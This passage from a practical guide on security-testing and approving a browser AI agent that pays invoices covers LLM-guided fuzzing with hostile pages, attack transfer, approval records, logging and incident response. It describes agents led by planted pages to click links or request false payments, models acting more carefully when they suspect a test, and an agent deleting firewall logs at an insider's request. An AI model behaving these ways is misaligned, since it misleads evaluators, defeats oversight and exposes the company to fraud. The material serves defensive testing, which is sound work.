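Fuzzing finds software flaws by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) applies this method to browser agents. A language model writes a hostile page, which opens in a real browser tab. The fuzzer then gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising the page, and checks whether it clicks a planted link. The language model uses the result to write the next page.

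All the browsers and extensions Cohen tested blocked the simple attacks. By the tenth round of rewriting the attacks, even the best failed in 58% to 74% of cases. Summarising a page was the riskiest feature, with a 73% attack success rate. These are preliminary October 2025 results from a single researcher, and clicking a link is much less serious than making a payment, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a current product.

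The method suits a buyer because it tests the finished extension with its safeguards in place, in the browser where staff will use it. Scoring each test by whether the agent clicks also avoids arguments about what the agent meant. The invoice company could run Cohen's public tool against its imitation portal and replace the planted link with the consent page from its list of goals. This tests only the browser, so the company should then try any page that succeeds against the full chain of tools.

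### When a model notices the test

A model that detects a test may behave more carefully than it would in real use, which makes the measured attack success rate too low. Small clues can reveal a test, such as the labels in the code of Hossen's earlier test pages.

The tester should remove anything that looks artificial, such as suppliers named "Test Company" or a mailbox with only one message. Chen and colleagues kept their pages realistic by starting from live ones and replacing the private details, and the invoice company can do the same with old supplier emails. The company can also run the same 50 attacks in a deliberately artificial copy and in the realistic one. If the agent resists more attacks in the artificial copy, the test is affecting its behaviour, and the true rate of successful attacks may be higher than either result.

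If the product shows the model's reasoning, the tester should check it for remarks about being tested and count trials with such remarks separately, not as passes. The model may also suspect a test without saying so. The direct tests of the robot don't have this problem, because the accounting system applies its limits whether or not the model suspects a test.

### When the product changes after the test

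A test result applies to the versions tested. The tester should record the versions and settings of the model, extension, sandbox image and robot procedure, and include any older model the vendor may send some requests to. The tester should also add every attack that succeeded or came close to a permanent collection.

After a change, the company reruns its collection of attacks and adds new ones, because the vendor may have fixed only the old ones. Trials of the previous version don't count towards the 300 required for the new one. A rerun of 60 trials in which no attack succeeds rules out only success rates above about 5%, so it is enough for a small change to a button but not for a new model.

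### When the vendor doesn't allow testing

If the contract doesn't include the right to test, the company should ask for written permission that names the account and the dates. A vendor that refuses may still agree to run the company's attacks itself and return the full logs.

Failing that, the company can test a stand-in, such as an open-source browser agent using the same model, if the model's terms permit it. Attacks often carry over from one agent to another. Zhang and colleagues developed pop-ups against one model and reused them unchanged on two others, where they succeeded in 84% to 95% of browser-agent runs. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. So an attack that beats a robust stand-in is a serious warning about the real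 product. If the stand-in resists every attack, the company learns much less, because the real product has different instructions and safeguards.

The company can always test the systems it controls without the vendor's permission. It can assume that the hosted agent will follow every hostile instruction. It can then send the resulting requests to the robot and the test accounting system and see which succeed. Before approval, the company has to repair any limit that lets a false payment through.

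## Approving, setting conditions and reviewing again

After the tests, a senior manager decides whether to approve the agent for service, approve it with conditions, allow a limited trial or refuse it.

| Decision | Findings that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Approve | The agent passed every check for its risk tier with the settings it arrived with |
| Approve with conditions | It failed some checks, the company fixed the causes with settings or limits it controls, and the repeated tests passed |
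| Limited trial | Every limit held, but an important question remains that only real work can answer |
| Refuse | A serious fault remains that the company can neither fix nor contain, or the vendor gave an answer that should stop approval |

Outright approval will be rare for an agent that makes payments. The invoice agent needs a separate mailbox, a short list of sites and payment limits, so it can be approved only with conditions.

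A trial is useful for finding out how the agent will perform on real work, including how often the comparison with purchase orders will stop genuine invoices. It is a bad compromise for an agent that failed a security test, because attackers can send false invoices during a trial too. The invoice company might run a four-week trial with ten suppliers and a limit of $2,000 a day, and decide beforehand which results would end it.

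US federal agencies decide whether to authorize systems under SP 800-37, a risk management framework last revised by NIST (2018). An official refuses authorization if the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately. If the system is already running, all activity stops. The official can also withdraw authorization if the system's owner breaks the conditions of approval. A company should adopt both rules. Otherwise, a pilot that staff started before the review could easily keep running after a refusal.

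### Which faults a setting can cure

A setting fixes a fault if the company controls it, the agent and ordinary users can't change it back, and the test that failed passes with the setting on. Someone also has to recheck the setting after each update.

| Fault | Who can cure it | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| The extension can read every site | The company | Restrict it through browser policy |
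| The robot's account can change bank details | The company | Remove that right |
| Sandboxed code can look up outside names | The company, if the product has a setting that blocks lookups | Block them, or choose another product |
| Another extension can command the agent | The vendor | Use a separate browser profile until a fix arrives |
| Sandboxed code can escape to the host | The vendor | Refuse, unless the host holds nothing of value |
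| Nobody records the agent's tool calls | The vendor | Refuse |
| Hostile text can steer the model | Nobody, completely | Limit what a steered agent can do |

When only the vendor can fix a fault, the company can still approve the agent if the company's own controls contain the problem. The approval should set a deadline for the vendor's fix, because a temporary workaround can easily become permanent without one.

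### How long approvals take, and what staff do meanwhile

Most figures on this subject come from companies that sell related products. Steffen (2026), in *The State of AI Friction*, surveyed 152 IT and security leaders for Protegrity, a data security company. About 83% agreed that security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects. Of the 126 who answered a question about how long the delay lasted, a third said days or weeks, 37% said one to three months, and 29% said four months or more. These times are for delays, not whole reviews. The 83% may be too high, because people tend to agree when asked whether they agree with a statement.

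Steffen also found that 43% frequently launched important agents with restricted functions because of security concerns, and treats this as a drawback. Some of these restrictions may be drawbacks, but a company is better off if its invoice agent can't change bank details.

Slow approval leads some staff to use unapproved tools. Merge, a software company, surveyed 1,500 US employees outside IT and security in July for *The 2026 state of enterprise AI governance* (2026) and found that 28% skip asking for permission because approval is so slow. In a March survey of 492 knowledge workers for Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 52% had used AI at work without approval, and 57% gave a slow or difficult approval process as a reason. If the 57% covers only those who had used unapproved tools, that is about 30% of all the workers surveyed, close to Merge's figure.

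Convenience and habit were more common reasons. In Okta's survey, 80% found it easier to use their own accounts and 78% said their team considered it normal. Approving a tool doesn't necessarily stop people from using others. ITPro's *Upskill your staff in AI or expect them to quit, says Gartner* quotes a Gartner analyst as saying that 88% of employees with access to company AI also use personal AI tools for work. Gartner (2026) surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries.

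Whether employees have an approved alternative also matters. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 UK and US employees by BlackFog, a security company. According to TechIntelPro, 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if there was no approved option.

None of these surveys compared companies with strict reviews to those with lenient ones. They are reasonable evidence that waiting drives some people away, but not that thorough testing does. A company can therefore keep its tests and shorten the wait. It can decide Low-tier requests within a few days, give the other requesters a decision date, and offer them a usable alternative in the meantime. During the review of the invoice agent, the clerk could download invoices by hand and give them to an approved AI tool with no access to email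 or payments.

### The approval record

The approval record should fit on one page, because someone may need to consult it quickly during an incident. This one uses invented versions and test results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved with conditions, 14 December 2026 |
| Task | Read supplier invoices and request payment of those that match a purchase order |
| Versions | Extension 2.4.1, model release of 2 November 2026, sandbox image 14 and robot procedure 3.2, all pinned |
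| Accounts | Agent: its own webmail, portal and control-server accounts. Robot: its own accounting account. Sandbox: none |
| Permitted sites | Agent: the webmail host and 60 named portals. Robot: the accounting system. Sandbox: none |
| Permitted actions | Agent: download invoices, send replies with fixed wording, and start one robot procedure with an invoice number and an amount. Robot: enter payments to suppliers on file |
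| Limits | $5,000 per invoice and $20,000 between completed checks. Two people for any change of bank details. A clerk checks every payment before the four o'clock run, and the robot can add none after the check |
| Test results | 0 of 300 varied attacks succeeded, including 0 of 60 that tried to get a false invoice paid. When a program adapted 20 attacks, 3 led the agent to request a false payment, and the robot refused all 3. All 9 canary tests passed |
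| Residual risk: money | Up to $20,000 could go to suppliers on file if false invoices match open purchase orders and the clerk misses them. Up to $20,000 could reach a stranger, but only if someone also fools both people who handle bank details |
| Residual risk: data | About 1,200 invoices could leak from the mailbox |
| Residual risk: likelihood | The tests cannot rule out a successful attack this year |
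| Accepted by | Managing director (name and signature). Sponsor: head of finance. Custodian: automation engineer |
| Expires | 14 June 2027 |

The 1,200 invoices are three months' worth, assuming older messages move to an archive the agent can't open. With figures like these, the managing director can judge the risk without interpreting an attack success rate.

The person who accepts the risk should answer for the loss. In many companies, an employee who connects an AI tool effectively accepts the risk for everyone. *Shadow AI slipping past governance despite bigger budgets* (Tilo, 2026) reports on a poll of 400 North American IT and cybersecurity professionals by DNSFilter, a security company. Among organisations whose employees use AI tools for work, 37% let employees connect a new one to company systems and notify IT only afterwards. In another 6.5%, employees don't notify IT at all.

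NIST doesn't require an expiry date when an organisation approves a shared or cloud service that someone else runs, but it expects the provider to report significant changes. The invoice company depends on several vendors that might not report them, and a fixed expiry date ensures that somebody reviews the approval again. Six months also matches how often the sponsor and custodian of a Critical-tier tool reconfirm their responsibility.

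### Events that reopen the review

Some changes require a new review before the approval expires. The company needs a way to detect each of these changes and a safe arrangement until the review is complete.

| Event | How the company notices | Until the review is complete |
|---|---|---|
| New permission | Compare each new manifest with the approved one, and check the rights of the agent's and robot's accounts weekly | Keep the old version, or remove the new right |
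| Model change | Check the model name in every log entry, and read the vendor's notices | Stop the agent from starting the robot |
| New connection between tools | Compare the data map each month with the apps approved in webmail, the procedures open to the agent and the extensions in its profile | Disconnect it |
| Change of owner | Check the developer's name and contact address in the extension store weekly | Block updates |
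| Serious flaw | Compare vendors' advisories with the versions in the record | Turn off the affected part |
| Use beyond the approved task | Set alerts for refused requests and unfamiliar sites, and count tasks and payees weekly | Pause the agent and find out who changed its work |

A change of owner is easy to overlook because the extension keeps its name and works as before. QuickLens, an extension for searching the screen with Google Lens, had 7,000 users. According to Cyberwarzone's *Chrome extensions turned malicious after ownership transfer*, it went on sale in October 2025, changed hands on 1 February 2026 and received a malicious update on 17 February. The update kept the original functions but added code to remove websites' security protections. Checking the developer's details weekly would have given reviewers at least two chances to notice the sale before the update arrived.

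A flaw is serious for this purpose if it could defeat one of the limits in the record, even if its published severity score is as low as the Edge flaw's.

When a change reopens a review, NIST advises re-examining only the affected controls and reusing earlier results where possible. For a new supplier portal, for example, this mainly means checking the site list and running a few attack trials on that portal. If the managing director leaves, the successor should read the record and either sign it or change its conditions.

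### Logs that show who did what

With separate accounts and a shared task number, an investigator can tell the agent's actions from the clerk's and the robot's. The log for one invoice might look like this:

| Time | Who acted | Account | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Clerk | Clerk's own | Told the agent to collect new invoices |
| 09:03 | Agent | Agent's portal account | Downloaded invoice 7714 |
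| 09:04 | Sandbox | None | Returned the invoice number and $1,950 |
| 09:05 | Agent | Agent's control-server account | Asked the robot to pay invoice 7714 |
| 09:07 | Robot | Robot's accounting account | Entered the payment |
| 15:10 | Clerk | Clerk's own | Approved the payment |

Each of the agent's log entries should also give the model and tool versions, the exact inputs, the document the agent had just read, and whether the system allowed the request. The log should include refused requests because they may be the first sign of an attack.

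Comparing logs from different systems can expose a missing step. If webmail recorded a message from the agent's account but the extension recorded no matching tool call, a person or another program was probably using that account. If the robot made a payment without a request from the agent, somebody started the robot another way.

The agent must not be able to change these logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has the necessary permissions, so it does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete them.

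The agencies don't set a retention period, so the company must estimate how long a problem might go unnoticed. A supplier may take months to complain about a missing payment, and an auditor may find a false payment only after the financial year ends. Eighteen months is a reasonable minimum for the short log of actions, as it covers a full year and six months for the audit. Accounting law may require the company to keep payment records for longer.

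Screenshots and full conversations take more space and contain more private information, so the company could delete them after 90 days unless investigators need them. If a vendor deletes its logs sooner, the company should export them every day.

### What to do when something goes wrong

Anyone who notices a suspicious payment or message should be able to start these steps without waiting for proof of an attack:

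1. Stop the robot. The custodian cancels its jobs, removes the agent's right to start new ones and holds the four o'clock payment run. If money has already left, the company calls its bank.
2. Revoke sessions and keys. Working from a clean computer, an administrator signs the agent's and robot's accounts out everywhere, cancels any outside apps they approved, and replaces their passwords and keys.
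3. Remove the extension. The administrator copies the browser profile for the investigators, then blocks the extension by its identifier so that synchronisation can't bring it back.
4. Preserve the sandbox and logs. The engineer turns off automatic deletion, saves a copy of any sandbox still running and exports the vendors' logs. Nobody should restart that copy on a connected computer, because hostile code inside it could restart too.
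5. Check what changed. Staff compare payments, suppliers' bank details, mailbox forwarding rules, robot procedures and user accounts with the last copy they trust. They also read the messages the agent sent.

The robot comes first because payments are the hardest action to undo. A second person, if available, should begin the fourth step immediately because the sandbox deletes itself after each invoice. The Mini Shai-Hulud malware is an exception to this order because the company has to remove it before replacing any keys.

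Acting quickly may not be enough to limit the loss. If the robot makes a $5,000 payment every two minutes, it reaches its $20,000 limit in eight minutes, probably before anyone notices. The four o'clock hold therefore matters more than a fast response. The company should still rehearse the steps on its test copy and record how long each one takes.

### Why deleting the tool can leave access alive

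Deleting the extension may not end the access it obtained. A stolen login cookie can keep working until the website ends the session. An outside app that the agent approved keeps its own access to the mailbox, and a forwarding rule continues to send mail to the attacker. Any desktop program that worked with the extension also stays installed.

Arete, a security company, described five malicious extensions discovered in January 2026 that posed as tools for business software such as Workday and NetSuite. They let attackers hijack users' sessions and take over their accounts. Uninstalling an extension would not have ended a session an attacker had already copied.

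Personal accounts make it harder to cut off an AI tool's access. In Merge's survey, 47% of employees signed in to AI tools with a personal login or token instead of access provided by IT. The company can't close an employee's personal account with an AI vendor, so it has to revoke that account's access to company email, storage and accounting systems and ask the employee to delete any company data the vendor holds.

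A revoked permission may keep working for a while if a system stores earlier approvals. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over part of a customer-support agent and uses its stored approvals to reach account functions that should require a new check each time. After revoking access, the administrator should therefore try the old session and key, and keep the agent switched off until both fail.
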